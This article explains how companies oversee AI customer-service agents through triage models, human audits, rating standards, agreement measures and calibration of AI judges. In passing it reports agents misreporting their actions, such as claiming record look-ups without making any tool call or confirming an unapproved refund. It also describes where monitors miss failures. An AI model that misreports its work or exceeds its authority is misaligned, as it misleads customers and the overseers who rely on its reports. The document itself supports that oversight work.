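# Human review of AI customer conversations: AI triage with people making the final decision

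## What gets reviewed, when, and by whom

In human review of AI customer conversations, people check what an AI system has told a company's customers and what it has done for them. Companies now let these systems answer questions, change bookings and pay refunds in far more conversations than any staff could read. Usually, a second AI system goes through all the conversations and picks out the ones most likely to have gone wrong. A person then reads those and decides whether something did go wrong and what should happen next.

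Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her new kettle arrived cracked. The AI agent, the system that talks to customers and can act for them, apologises and tells her to pay the return postage, although the shop's policy is to pay it when goods arrive damaged. She doesn't know this, so she thanks the AI agent and pays. That night the triage model, a separate AI system that scores conversations and decides which ones a person should see, gives the conversation a high risk score and flags it. In the morning a reviewer, who makes the final decision, checks it against the returns policy and records a serious failure, meaning a breach of the company's written standard bad enough to need correction. The shop refunds the postage, and somebody fixes the instruction that caused the error and looks for other customers who got the same answer.

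A failure at any step of this process can go unnoticed at the others. If the triage model doesn't flag the transcript, nobody at the shop hears about the kettle. If the reviewer skims the transcript, they may approve the wrong answer. And if nobody acts on a correct verdict, the customer is no better off.

### Before, during or after

The reviewer in the kettle case stepped in the next morning, after the customer had paid. A company can also involve a person earlier, but doing so has drawbacks.

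The earliest point of review is approval, where the AI agent drafts a reply or proposes an action and a person must agree before anything happens. Only this arrangement can stop a mistake before it affects the customer, but a person has to check every item and the customer has to wait. How much the wait matters depends on the job. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams running AI agents in live or pilot use. Fifteen had work that could wait, in some cases overnight. In one team, engineers carried out the agent's recommendations themselves. A customer in a chat window won't wait overnight. The teams with customer-facing systems tended to require approval only at critical steps, which for a shop might mean large refunds but not questions about opening hours.

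Handover comes next, with a person taking over from the AI agent while the customer is still in the conversation. That person may be able to rescue a conversation that is going badly but can't take back what the AI agent has already said, and staff must be available when the trouble occurs. In a survey of 3,566 customers by Gartner (2026), 87 percent said that companies using generative AI for customer service must offer access to a person.

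Human review can require a lot of staff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covers 11,069 customer chats at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in which an AI agent answered under a human worker's supervision. A monitoring algorithm called for a handover when a request exceeded the AI agent's abilities or when the customer showed frustration or doubt, and supervisors could also step in before the algorithm did. The AI agent finished only 35.0 percent of the chats without a handover or a supervisor stepping in, even though all the chats counted as suitable for AI. A customer who was content with a wrong answer, like the woman with the kettle who said thank you, would set off none of these triggers.

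The third kind of review, the audit, happens after the conversation ends. It comes too late to prevent harm in that conversation, but it can lead the company to repair the harm and can prevent many later failures of the same kind. It also costs the least per conversation of the three, because no customer is waiting and the company can choose what to read.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines two of these options. Grow Therapy, a US company whose staff wrote most of the paper, runs an AI coach for people between therapy sessions and had logged 352,649 conversations. During each conversation, a separate language model checks the client's messages for signs of danger. At the highest level of concern, it pauses the conversation, shows crisis contacts and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore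 access. Afterwards, another model scores every conversation. Clinicians review safety events first. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations and a higher share of those that scored low or ran unusually long.

The audit found faults in both the coach and its live safety monitor. Clinicians found that the monitor was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services when they didn't need them, and the company adjusted the threshold. The clinicians also found that the coach was siding with clients against other people in their lives. Clients would be unlikely to report either fault.

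Grow Therapy chose not to have clinicians approve every reply. Scult and colleagues argue that approving every reply would remove much of the point of help between sessions, and that it would not be safe either, because people are bad at watching for rare errors. The paper is a company's account of its own product, so it is better evidence that the arrangement can run at this scale than that it catches most of what it should catch.

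### The call-centre inheritance

Audits are much older than AI agents. *Electronic monitoring in the workplace* traces the practice of listening in on telephone operators to the 1920s. For *Workers squawk as bosses monitor their telephone 'manners'* (1987), a Christian Science Monitor reporter watched a supervisor in a room beside the operators' floor. The supervisor could hear every word of a directory-assistance operator's calls and see every keystroke without the operator knowing.

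The trade called this service observation. *The Electronic Supervisor*, a 1987 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes listeners checking for courtesy, proper procedure and correct information, the last because an employer might be liable for what its staff told the public. At American Express, supervisors rated calls against set criteria, and a separate quality worker also listened. Other companies had no fixed rule for how often to listen or how to rate calls. At one government agency, there were stories of supervisors who listened to certain workers almost constantly to collect enough mistakes to discipline them. Triage models bring back the problem with this early practice, which is that calls picked because they looked bad are poor evidence of how the work usually goes.

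People only ever reviewed a small share of calls. *The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007) surveyed almost 2,500 centres in 17 countries and found that the typical centre monitored each worker's calls about once a fortnight. The typical call lasted 190 seconds. In a March 2013 webinar poll of 115 people, published in Robinson's *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month*, two-thirds checked six calls or fewer per worker per month. A worker who spends five hours a day on calls of that length takes roughly 2,000 a month, so six calls is about 0.3 percent of them. A higher estimate, from *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), puts the usual share at under 5 percent.

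Reviewing a handful of calls was defensible for its original purpose, which was judging a worker. A person's habits repeat from call to call, so a few calls give a supervisor a fair idea of whether someone is polite and knows the refund rules. But it was never a good way to find the particular calls that went badly wrong.

At high volume, reviewers can't realistically read every conversation, and a small random sample misses most serious failures. If a company's AI agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and 1,000 of them contain a serious failure (both numbers are invented), reviewers who read a random 5 percent will come across about 50 of the failures and miss the other 950. *LogiDebrief* (2025) reports that staff at a US emergency call centre took 11.5 minutes on average to review a call and reviewed 3.32 percent of calls. At that pace, 100,000 conversations would take about 19,000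 hours a month, or roughly 120 people working full time. A routine customer chat is quicker to judge than an emergency call, but even at three minutes each the company would need about 30 full-time reviewers.

ContactBabel's *Quality & Call Recording* (2026), based on a survey of 215 UK contact-centre managers and directors, states that nobody can listen to every call. Ninety percent of respondents said that lack of time to analyse their data was a problem. A vendor of call-analysis software sponsored the extract, but the arithmetic above independently supports the same conclusion.

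### What companies with AI agents do now

Companies can now buy software that divides the work between a triage model and human reviewers. Google Cloud's *Sampling rules* describes one such product, which automatically scores conversations handled by human staff or AI agents, then selects some for people to evaluate. The company using it sets the filter (for example, a low quality score, a long conversation or a handover), the number or percentage of conversations to select, and how often to select them.

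It is harder to establish how many companies have people check their AI agents' work. The most widely circulated figure, that 74 percent of deployed AI agents depend on human evaluation, comes from Pan and colleagues. Besides their interviews, they ran an online survey of people who build AI agents. They received 306 valid responses and kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Of these, 74 percent reported human-in-the-loop evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check outputs for correctness, and 52 percent reported using a language model as a judge.

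The 74 percent represents 23 of the 31 respondents who answered this question, not a share of all 86 systems, because every question was optional. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from the high fifties to the mid-eighties. Respondents could also tick several methods, so the answer shows that people take part in evaluation, not that they do most of it, although the paper's abstract describes the systems as depending "primarily" on human evaluation. The figure includes checks during development as well as checks on live output. About half of the systems served a company's own employees, and only 40 percent served outside customers. The data are from April to November 2025, which is old for this field, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as fixed prevalence rates.

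Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also had people reviewing. In the two cases the paper cites, an insurance-claims system and an assistant for cloud engineers and business staff, the judge gave each response a confidence score. Experts reviewed the low-confidence responses, and people also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Clinicians at Grow Therapy follow a similar routine.

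People may read very little even when a process includes human review. In a survey of 600 contact-centre leaders, Scorebuddy's *Quarterly QA & CX Intelligence Pulse, Second Edition* reports that 12 percent of AI-generated quality scores always get a human review. Scorebuddy sells quality software, and the figure doesn't show how many scores are reviewed occasionally. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a more extreme case from outside customer service. The AI monitors that Anthropic runs over AI agents' activity flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. The description "a person reviews flagged cases" would fit both that system and one in which people read every flag.

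### Four measures, and why better AI agents make them harder

To compare arrangements like these, it helps to have a few standard measures. Go back to the company with 100,000 conversations a month, and suppose, again purely for illustration, that its triage model sorts them like this:

| | Serious failure | Sound conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
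| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that contain a serious failure, here 1,000 of 100,000, or 1 percent. Sensitivity is the share of serious failures that the triage model flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of conversations without a serious failure that the model does not flag, here 94,050 of 99,000, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that contain a serious failure, here 800 of 5,750, or about 14 percent.

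A model with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity is wrong in six of every seven flags it raises, which is more often than people tend to expect. Sound conversations outnumber failures 99 to 1, so even a 5 percent error rate on sound conversations produces far more false flags than correct ones. A company can measure its precision by having people read the flagged conversations. The other three measures all depend on the 200 failures in the "Not flagged" row, which nobody has read.

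Now suppose the AI agent improves until only 100 conversations a month contain a serious failure. Customers are much better off. If the triage model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 80 of the conversations with a serious failure and 4,995 conversations without one. Reviewers have nearly as much to read as before but find a tenth as many failures. Precision drops to 1.6 percent, so they read about 63 flagged conversations for each failure, up from about seven.

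Failures also become harder to count. At the old base rate, a random sample of 500 conversations would contain about five failures on average. At the new rate, there is a 60 percent chance that it contains none, and a sample without failures does little to distinguish 100 failures a month from zero. A lower base rate also doesn't guarantee that fewer customers are harmed. If the company responds by giving the AI agent ten times as many conversations, it will again have 1,000 serious failures a month, now spread through a million transcripts.

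Scult and colleagues cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay alert for rare events for more than half an hour. They add that more accurate AI shifts the reviewer's job from active judgement towards this kind of watching. A reviewer who spends 11.5 minutes on each conversation in a random sample would find a serious failure about every 19 hours at the old base rate, and about every 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, at the new one.

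## Writing the standard reviewers apply

The reviewer in the kettle case had an easy decision because the shop had a written rule about who pays the postage on damaged goods. Companies have no such rule for much of what they want from a conversation. Before anyone can count serious failures, somebody has to turn "a good conversation" into questions that two reviewers would answer the same way after reading the same transcript separately. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly recommends test cases for agents on which two experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict.

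### A vague question and its repair

Google's *Quality AI best practices*, written for companies that use its contact-centre scoring software, contains both a vague question and a precise one. The vague one is a rating from 0 to 5 of how effectively the agent and customer communicated. Its instructions list seven factors, from clarity to collaboration, with no rule for weighing them, and include a warning that people may interpret the same conversation differently.

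In the kettle conversation, the AI agent was clear and polite and the customer thanked it, so a reviewer could reasonably give it a 5. Two more of Google's sample questions each award one point, one for a proper greeting and one for a conversation that ended "concluded" and not escalated to a manager. Google doesn't present the three questions as a single scorecard, but a company that combined them could give the conversation seven points out of seven even though the customer would have paid postage she didn't owe.

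Google's precise question is whether the agent dealt with the customer's main concern before trying to sell something else. Reviewers answer "yes" if the agent resolved the problem first, "no" if the sales pitch came first, and "N/A" if there was no pitch. They only have to find the resolution and the pitch and check which came first.

The shop can repair its own questions in the same way. "How well did the agent handle the return?" becomes "Did every statement about costs, rights and deadlines match the policy in force that day?" An invented set of four questions might look like this:

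| Question | Answer "no" when | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did every statement about costs, rights and deadlines match the policy? | Any statement contradicts the policy or omits a condition that applied to this customer | The policy as it stood that day |
| Did the agent do everything it told the customer it had done? | A refund, booking or change is missing or different | Order and payment records |
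| If the customer showed a listed sign of vulnerability, such as bereavement or debt, did the agent follow the procedure? | A sign appears and the agent carried on as usual | The list and the procedure |
| Was the agent's tone free of blame, mockery and brush-offs? | The reviewer can quote the offending sentence | The transcript |

A reviewer can't answer the second question from the transcript. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent writes "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Ordinary software can often make this check. In Anthropic's sample test for a refund case, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and processed the refund, while a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

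Detailed guidelines take time to write and read, but there is good evidence that they help. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Members of the group that answered from personal feeling agreed with each other 73.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent in the group given a short definition of hate speech and 93.7 percent in the group given full guidelines. The short definition did no better than none, so a one-line scorecard may not make reviewers more consistent. Tweets are much shorter than customer conversations, so the size of the gain from full guidelines may not carry over.

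### Severity, unit and "cannot tell"

The verdict on a conversation can't just count the four answers equally, because some failures matter more than others. Google lets companies assign points to each answer and combines them into a conversation score. That score can be useful for following trends, but points for politeness can offset points lost for a wrong refund. Grading a conversation by the worst thing that happened in it is a better way to find serious failures.

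The shop might use three levels. A minor failure is clumsy but does the customer no harm, a moderate one wastes their time, and a serious one loses them money or a right, exposes private information or puts them in danger. The standard should settle in advance whether small sums, such as a few pounds of postage, count as serious, because otherwise each reviewer will pick their own threshold. It could, for example, treat any money the shop owes a customer as serious, whatever the amount.

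The company must also decide whether a verdict applies to a message, a conversation or a customer's whole history, because a failure rate means little without its unit. Suppose each of the 100,000 monthly conversations has ten messages from the AI agent, and each of the 1,000 serious failures comes from one bad message. Then the same agent fails in 0.1 percent of messages and 1 percent of conversations. If failures occur at random, about 11 percent of customers who write once a month will experience at least one within a year.

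The whole conversation is usually the sensible unit to review, because a reviewer can't tell whether a message such as "Yes, that's right" is wrong without reading the question before it. But some failures are visible only across several conversations, as when a widow who reported her husband's death in March gets a cheerful question about his account in May. Reviewers can judge the conversation, quote the message that failed, and open earlier contacts when the customer refers to them.

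Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, separate two reasons a reviewer may be unable to decide: missing context and an incomplete definition. If the payment records won't load, the reviewer lacks context. The definition is incomplete if the reviewer has all the records and can see that the kettle works but has a dent, and the policy doesn't define "damaged".

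If the form offers only "yes" and "no", reviewers have to guess in both situations, and nobody can later tell the guesses from the verdicts. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it's impossible to tell from forced answers how many people found both answers reasonable, unless the instructions specify what to do in that case. They propose adding a "Maybe" option and telling reviewers to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In their test on toxic online comments, the AI judge that ranked best when compared with forced human answers was 30 percent less consistent with people's decisions than the judge that was actually best, which had ranked second worst.

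A reviewer who answers "cannot tell" should give a reason. Cases marked "record missing" go to someone who can find the record, and cases marked "rule unclear" go to whoever owns the policy. The shop should also track how often each reviewer answers "cannot tell", since it is a tempting way to avoid a hard decision.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

To find out whether the questions work, the company has two reviewers read the same conversations separately and compares their verdicts. The obvious measure is the percentage on which they agree, but that looks impressive whenever most conversations pass. Suppose two reviewers each fail 10 of 100 conversations and agree on 90:

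| | Reviewer B fails | Reviewer B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A fails | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer A passes | 5 | 85 |

If both had picked their 10 failures by lottery, they would both fail a given conversation 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). So chance alone gives 82 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers actually fill:

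kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. In the table, the reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 conversations that at least one of them failed, so 0.44 is a fairer summary than 90 percent.

A real case looks much the same. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) had two people judge 60 test cases from a marketing-analytics assistant without knowing which 20 had failed an automated check. They agreed on 83.3 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.359, which means chance alone would have produced about 74 percent agreement. The published figures imply that one evaluator rejected 12 cases and the other six, and that only four cases were rejected by both.

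An AI judge agreed with the first evaluator less often, in 80 percent of cases, yet their kappa was higher, at 0.444. They both rejected more cases, so chance accounted for less of their agreement. With only 60 cases, though, neither kappa is very reliable. If the second evaluator had rejected one more of the cases that the first rejected, the kappa between the two people would also have been 0.44.

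Google advises its customers to aim for a kappa of at least 0.2, which is a very low bar. In the hate-speech experiment, Röttger and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa for larger groups. People who answered from personal feeling scored 0.20, and those with full guidelines scored 0.78. A company that stops at 0.2 may have a standard that produces about as much agreement as personal feeling does.

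Kappa can also be misleadingly low when failures are rare. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97 percent of the time on one measure of conversation quality, but their kappa was −0.01 because nearly everything got full marks. The shop would have the same problem, since a random 100 of its conversations contain about one serious failure. If one reviewer catches it and the other passes everything, they agree on 99 conversations but their kappa is zero. The conversations for this exercise should therefore include extra failures, and the company should look at the counts in the table as well as kappa. It also shouldn't compare the result with a kappa from a set with a very different share of failures.

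### Facts are easier to agree on than feelings

Agreement varies a lot between questions. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at NatWest, a British bank, that questions customers who report a suspicious payment and sorts the cases into fraud, scams and disputes. The bank's specialists held three rounds of test conversations with the agent and answered ten yes-or-no questions on matters such as compliance, factual accuracy, empathy and whether a customer might become frustrated. A language model, GPT-4.1, also gave conversations yes-or-no ratings.

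On objective criteria such as compliance and accuracy, the automated and human ratings agreed in 76 to 92 percent of cases. (The paper's results section gives the lower figure as 79 percent and doesn't explain the difference.) On empathy and frustration they agreed in about 60 percent. That is weak agreement, since two raters who each answered "yes" at random three-quarters of the time would agree in 62.5 percent of cases. Atreya and colleagues conclude that emotionally difficult cases may need human checks. But they don't report how often the specialists agreed with each other, so it is hard to know whether the problem was the model's judgment of empathy or the question itself.

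Other research suggests that much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from the question they are asked. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three communication experts rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The experts agreed well on whether the supporter explored the other person's experiences (a median of 0.76) or gave practical advice (0.77). They agreed much less on whether the response communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29). Language models tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with one another.

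*Substance over Style* (2025), a study of AI coaching, similarly found that experts and users agreed most on concrete questions about goal-setting. So a tone question should ask about something a reviewer can point to in the text. Even then, it will probably be the weakest of the four. Agreement among Kumar and colleagues' experts was only 0.35 to 0.51 on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. But those experts had little or no training in the rating schemes, and practice with a detailed standard might have raised the figures.

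### Building a reference set

A reference set is a collection of conversations whose verdicts the company has settled carefully enough to treat as correct. New reviewers learn from it, and the company can later use it to calibrate an AI judge or to test reviewers with hidden cases.

The first step is to find example conversations. Google asks for at least 100 per question and 40 per possible answer. If 1 percent of conversations contain a serious failure, reviewers would have to read about 4,000 random ones to find 40 failures, so most will have to come from complaints and flagged conversations. Some should still come from a random sample, or the set will contain only the kinds of failure that customers already report or the triage model already flags.

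Two reviewers then label every conversation without seeing each other's answers or the triage model's score. They should also note which clause of the standard they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that labelling projects usually don't record which rule led to each verdict. Recording it makes disagreements much quicker to explain, although the paper warns that people may decide on the verdict first and look for a rule afterwards.

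Next, the reviewers discuss the conversations on which they differed, and a third person decides any they can't resolve. Sometimes one reviewer missed a sentence. Often the clause they applied supports both readings, and then the company should rewrite it and recheck the earlier verdicts that relied on it. A majority vote is quicker, but it leaves the next reviewer with the same unclear clause. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), a study of empathy and negotiation in dialogue, three raters settled the final scores by majority vote.

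Practice rounds seem to help. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, the two main raters and an adjudicator began with 75 practice items, and agreement rose from 0.77 in practice to 0.88 on the empathy task that followed, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The items were different, so some of the rise may have come from easier material. The company should calculate agreement from the verdicts reviewers gave before they talked, since afterwards they will agree on almost everything. When the returns policy changes, somebody has to relabel the conversations it affects, or reviewers will learn the old rule from the set.

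### When both reviewers are right

All of this treats disagreement between reviewers as a fault to remove. A serious objection is that two people can read the same reply, understand it perfectly and still differ about whether it was cold. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people compared AI responses in emotional conversations. The two who agreed least about which response was better (a kappa of −0.02) also differed most in age, sex and mental-health history. Three people are far too few to establish a cause, but it would not be surprising if background mattered.

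Röttger and colleagues argue that how to treat disagreement depends on what the labels are for. If an organisation wants people to apply one stated view, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. But an organisation may instead want to record the range of views, and forcing agreement would destroy that information.

A company needs both approaches, for different questions. It has the authority to decide who pays return postage, and a reviewer who thinks the rule is mean should apply it and argue elsewhere for changing it. High agreement among reviewers won't show that the rule is fair, but writing it down gives people something definite to challenge. The company has no comparable authority over whether a customer felt brushed off, but it can write down a minimum that every reviewer enforces, such as no insults and no blame, and treat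 the rest as a matter of opinion to measure.

It probably makes more sense to get those opinions from customers than from reviewers. Röttger and colleagues note that a representative picture can take dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. In one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues used, the people who had shared their troubles also rated the replies they received. On six of nine questions, untrained raters agreed with those people more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11, though this may only mean that the untrained raters and the people who had shared their troubles both rated generously.

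In the remaining cases, such as the dented kettle, the company has the authority but its rule supports two reasonable readings. Guerdan and colleagues would leave the choice to whoever uses the ratings, since they know the consequences of each kind of mistake. For a shop, refunding a few pounds of postage it may not owe does less harm than refusing a customer who was entitled to it. The shop can refund the customer now and define "damaged" before a similar case comes up.

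## Ranking conversations by risk

Reviewers can use a written standard to recognise a serious failure, but the triage model has to estimate which of the month's 100,000 conversations contain one before anyone has read them. It can use fixed rules, the customer's behaviour, the log of the AI agent's actions, a language model's reading of the transcript, and disagreement between repeated readings. Each signal misses failures that another can catch, so it makes sense to combine them.

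### Rules and customer behaviour

Ordinary software can flag every conversation in which the AI agent paid a refund above some limit, or in which the customer mentioned a lawyer, a regulator or an injury. These rules cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why they flagged a conversation. They suit events so serious that a person should look at every one. But they only catch what somebody thought to include. A rule about large refunds wouldn't have flagged the kettle conversation, where the mistake was to charge a few pounds that the shop should have paid. Word lists also match words, not meaning, so they flag a customer who jokes about suing and miss one who hints at legal action by writing that her brother "does this for a living" and will be in touch.

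A customer who writes again about the same problem, asks for a human or leaves a low rating may have had a bad answer, but these signs are weaker evidence than they seem. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the inspection of an AI agent at Keeta, a food-delivery service run by the Chinese company Meituan. There, low satisfaction, a long conversation or repeated requests for a human can raise a conversation's suspicion score, but they can't place it among the strong cases unless the screening model also finds a visible defect and points to evidence of it in the record.

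That seems right, because people leave low ratings when a parcel is late or when the AI agent correctly refuses a refund. Customers who don't complain, like the woman with the kettle, are the more serious problem. Repeat contact also comes days later, so a model that scores conversations overnight has to rescore them when the customer returns.

### Checking the agent's words against the log

Software can also compare what the AI agent told the customer with the log of its actions, which exposes some failures with very little work. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, includes a customer who gives a username and email address and asks about a refund. In seven consecutive replies, the agent said it was looking up or validating something, but it never wrote the command that starts a look-up. The same model, Muse Glimmer 30B, made no tool calls in 660 of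 its 1,452 customer-service conversations.

Other mismatches are harder to see from the transcript. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user writes that Finance approved a refund on a call that morning and asks the agent to confirm it to the customer. The company requires a recorded approval and none exists, but someone who read only the conversation would find the confirmation reasonable.

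A log check misses failures that consist only of words. The shop's AI agent told the customer to pay the postage and took no action, so the log matches the conversation. The check also passes an action that the agent reported accurately but should not have taken, unless the software also compares the action with the policy.

### Scores from a language model

Catching a wrong statement about postage requires comparing it with the policy. A language model can do this by answering the same questions as a reviewer, using the policy and order records. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* describes this approach in call centres, where models answer questions such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern.

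As in the NatWest tests, how well AI scoring works depends on the question. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with trained human annotators on 242 retail and telecom conversations. The models and the annotators gave similar average scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns. On two safety measures, the human scores were three to six times the models' scores in telecom, but the gap was much smaller in retail.

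In telecom conversations, the models scored the agent roughly four to nine times as high as the human annotators did on achieving the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors. This kind of gap is a particular problem for triage, because a model that scores too generously won't flag bad conversations for review. The evidence is limited, though, because the annotators disagreed with each other most on this measure. The study also compares averages, so even a close match wouldn't show that people and models picked out the same bad conversations.

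Running a strong model over every conversation can be expensive, so a cheap classifier can filter them first. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built such a system at Microsoft to find eight behaviours in chatbot replies, such as claiming to have emotions. They set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 90 percent of the positives in their development data, and a language model then judged only what the classifier flagged. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, this cut calls to the language model by 97.1 percent.

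On replies that people had labelled, the two-stage system had an average sensitivity of 76 percent across the eight behaviours, compared with 78 percent for the language model alone. Its precision was higher, at 86 percent compared with 80 percent. Adding the first step therefore reduced sensitivity only slightly, but both versions missed more than a fifth of the instances of these behaviours on average.

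### Disagreement between repeated runs

A company can also run the language model several times on one transcript, or reword the question, and flag the conversation if the answers differ. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how much such disagreement reveals. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, then reworded, reordered and translated versions of them.

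Their counts imply that about 34 percent of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6 percent of the consistent ones. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but consistent answers were so much more common that they included 60 percent of the wrong answers. In 78 percent of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

Consistency isn't a good basis for choosing an AI judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small models, and the one that repeated its own scores more often agreed less with human ratings. Better models may not solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that as models get larger, inconsistent errors become much rarer, but errors that a model repeats every time stay about as common or become more common.

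### Ranking by expected harm

Suppose that these signals together give each conversation a probability of serious failure. The obvious next step is to put the highest probability at the top of the queue, but this ignores how bad the failure would be. Take a conversation with a 2 percent chance of a 5,000-dollar loss and another with a 40 percent chance of a 20-dollar loss. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the loss:

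- 0.02 × 5,000 dollars = 100 dollars
- 0.40 × 20 dollars = 8 dollars

Reviewers should start with the conversation ranked riskiest, even though they will find nothing wrong with it 98 percent of the time. They should know this, or they may conclude that the triage model is broken.

Many harms have no price, so the company has to decide how serious a leaked address or a missed sign of danger is compared with a lost refund. The severity levels in its standard are a natural place to set these values. The figures can be rough, since the ranking depends only on their relative sizes.

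The calculation also treats each conversation as a separate event, which works badly for AI agents. The kettle customer lost a few pounds, so her conversation would rank near the bottom even if the triage model rated the failure as certain. But if a faulty instruction gave 400 other customers the same answer, finding it in one conversation could allow the company to correct the error for all of them. When many conversations contain similar suspicious statements, the triage model should add up the losses across the group and send a reviewer one or two examples.

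### What the flags contain

However the company orders the queue, it has to stop somewhere. Suppose that combining signals has improved the shop's triage model, which now has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. In a month with 1,000 serious failures, it sorts the conversations like this:

| | Serious failure | Sound conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 2,970 | 3,870 |
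| Not flagged | 100 | 96,030 | 96,130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 3,870 flagged conversations, 900 are actual failures, so precision is about 23 percent, up from 14 percent. Raising specificity by another percentage point would remove another 990 false flags, while raising sensitivity by a point would catch only ten more failures.

The 100 missed failures are among 96,130 unflagged conversations, about one in 960. The company has to sample those conversations to estimate how many failures it missed.

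### Calibration

Expected harm is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If the 2 percent in the example should have been 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 5 dollars and the other conversation should come first. A triage model is calibrated if its probabilities match what reviewers find, so that about 20 percent of the conversations it scores at 20 percent contain a serious failure.

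To check whether the scores match actual failure rates, the company groups conversations by score, has people read some from each group, and compares the predicted rate with the observed one. If reviewers read 200 conversations scored around 40 percent and find 20 failures, the true rate is nearer 10 percent and the scores in that range are about four times too high. Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of conversations in each group. Reviewers need to read more conversations to check low scores, because even 500 conversations correctly scored at 2 percent would contain only about ten failures.

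The standard way to recalibrate raw scores is to fit a curve on labelled cases that converts them into observed rates. This changes the scores but not their order. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, point out that recalibration therefore can't fix a judge that ranks cases badly, and that the only remedy is a different judge. Recalibration can still change a ranking by expected harm, because the company multiplies each corrected probability by a loss that varies between conversations.

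### "Trust or Escalate"

Language models tend to be overconfident when they judge other models' work. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 72 percent of comparisons between two chatbot answers, but the probabilities it assigned to its choices were off by about 22 percentage points on average. The paper proposed a method for deciding when to accept an AI judge's verdict, with a guarantee of how often people would agree with the accepted verdicts.

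The method starts with "simulated annotators." The judge sees a few comparisons labelled by one person, then judges the new case. It repeats this with examples from other people, using five sets in the main experiments. The judge's confidence is the average of the resulting probabilities, which is low when the simulated annotators disagree. This cut the calibration error from 22 points to under 10. But examples with random labels also cut it to about 11 points, so most of the improvement on that test came from asking the judge several times with labelled examples in the prompt, rather than from imitating particular people.

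The company next uses 500 cases labelled by people to find a confidence threshold. Suppose it wants the judge to disagree with people in at most 10 percent of the cases above the threshold. It starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, counts the disagreements above it, and calculates a plausible upper limit for the true disagreement rate, given the small sample. Then it lowers the threshold step by step and stops before that upper limit passes 10 percent. For example, if 200 of the labelled cases clear a threshold, the judge can disagree with people on no more than 14 of them, or 7 percent, for that threshold to be accepted. The gap between 7 and 10 percent allows for chance variation in the sample.

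The judge then decides new cases when its confidence is above the threshold. Other cases go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. In customer service, those cases would go to a reviewer. Jung and colleagues prove that, at the settings they used, at least 90 percent of the thresholds chosen this way will meet the target.

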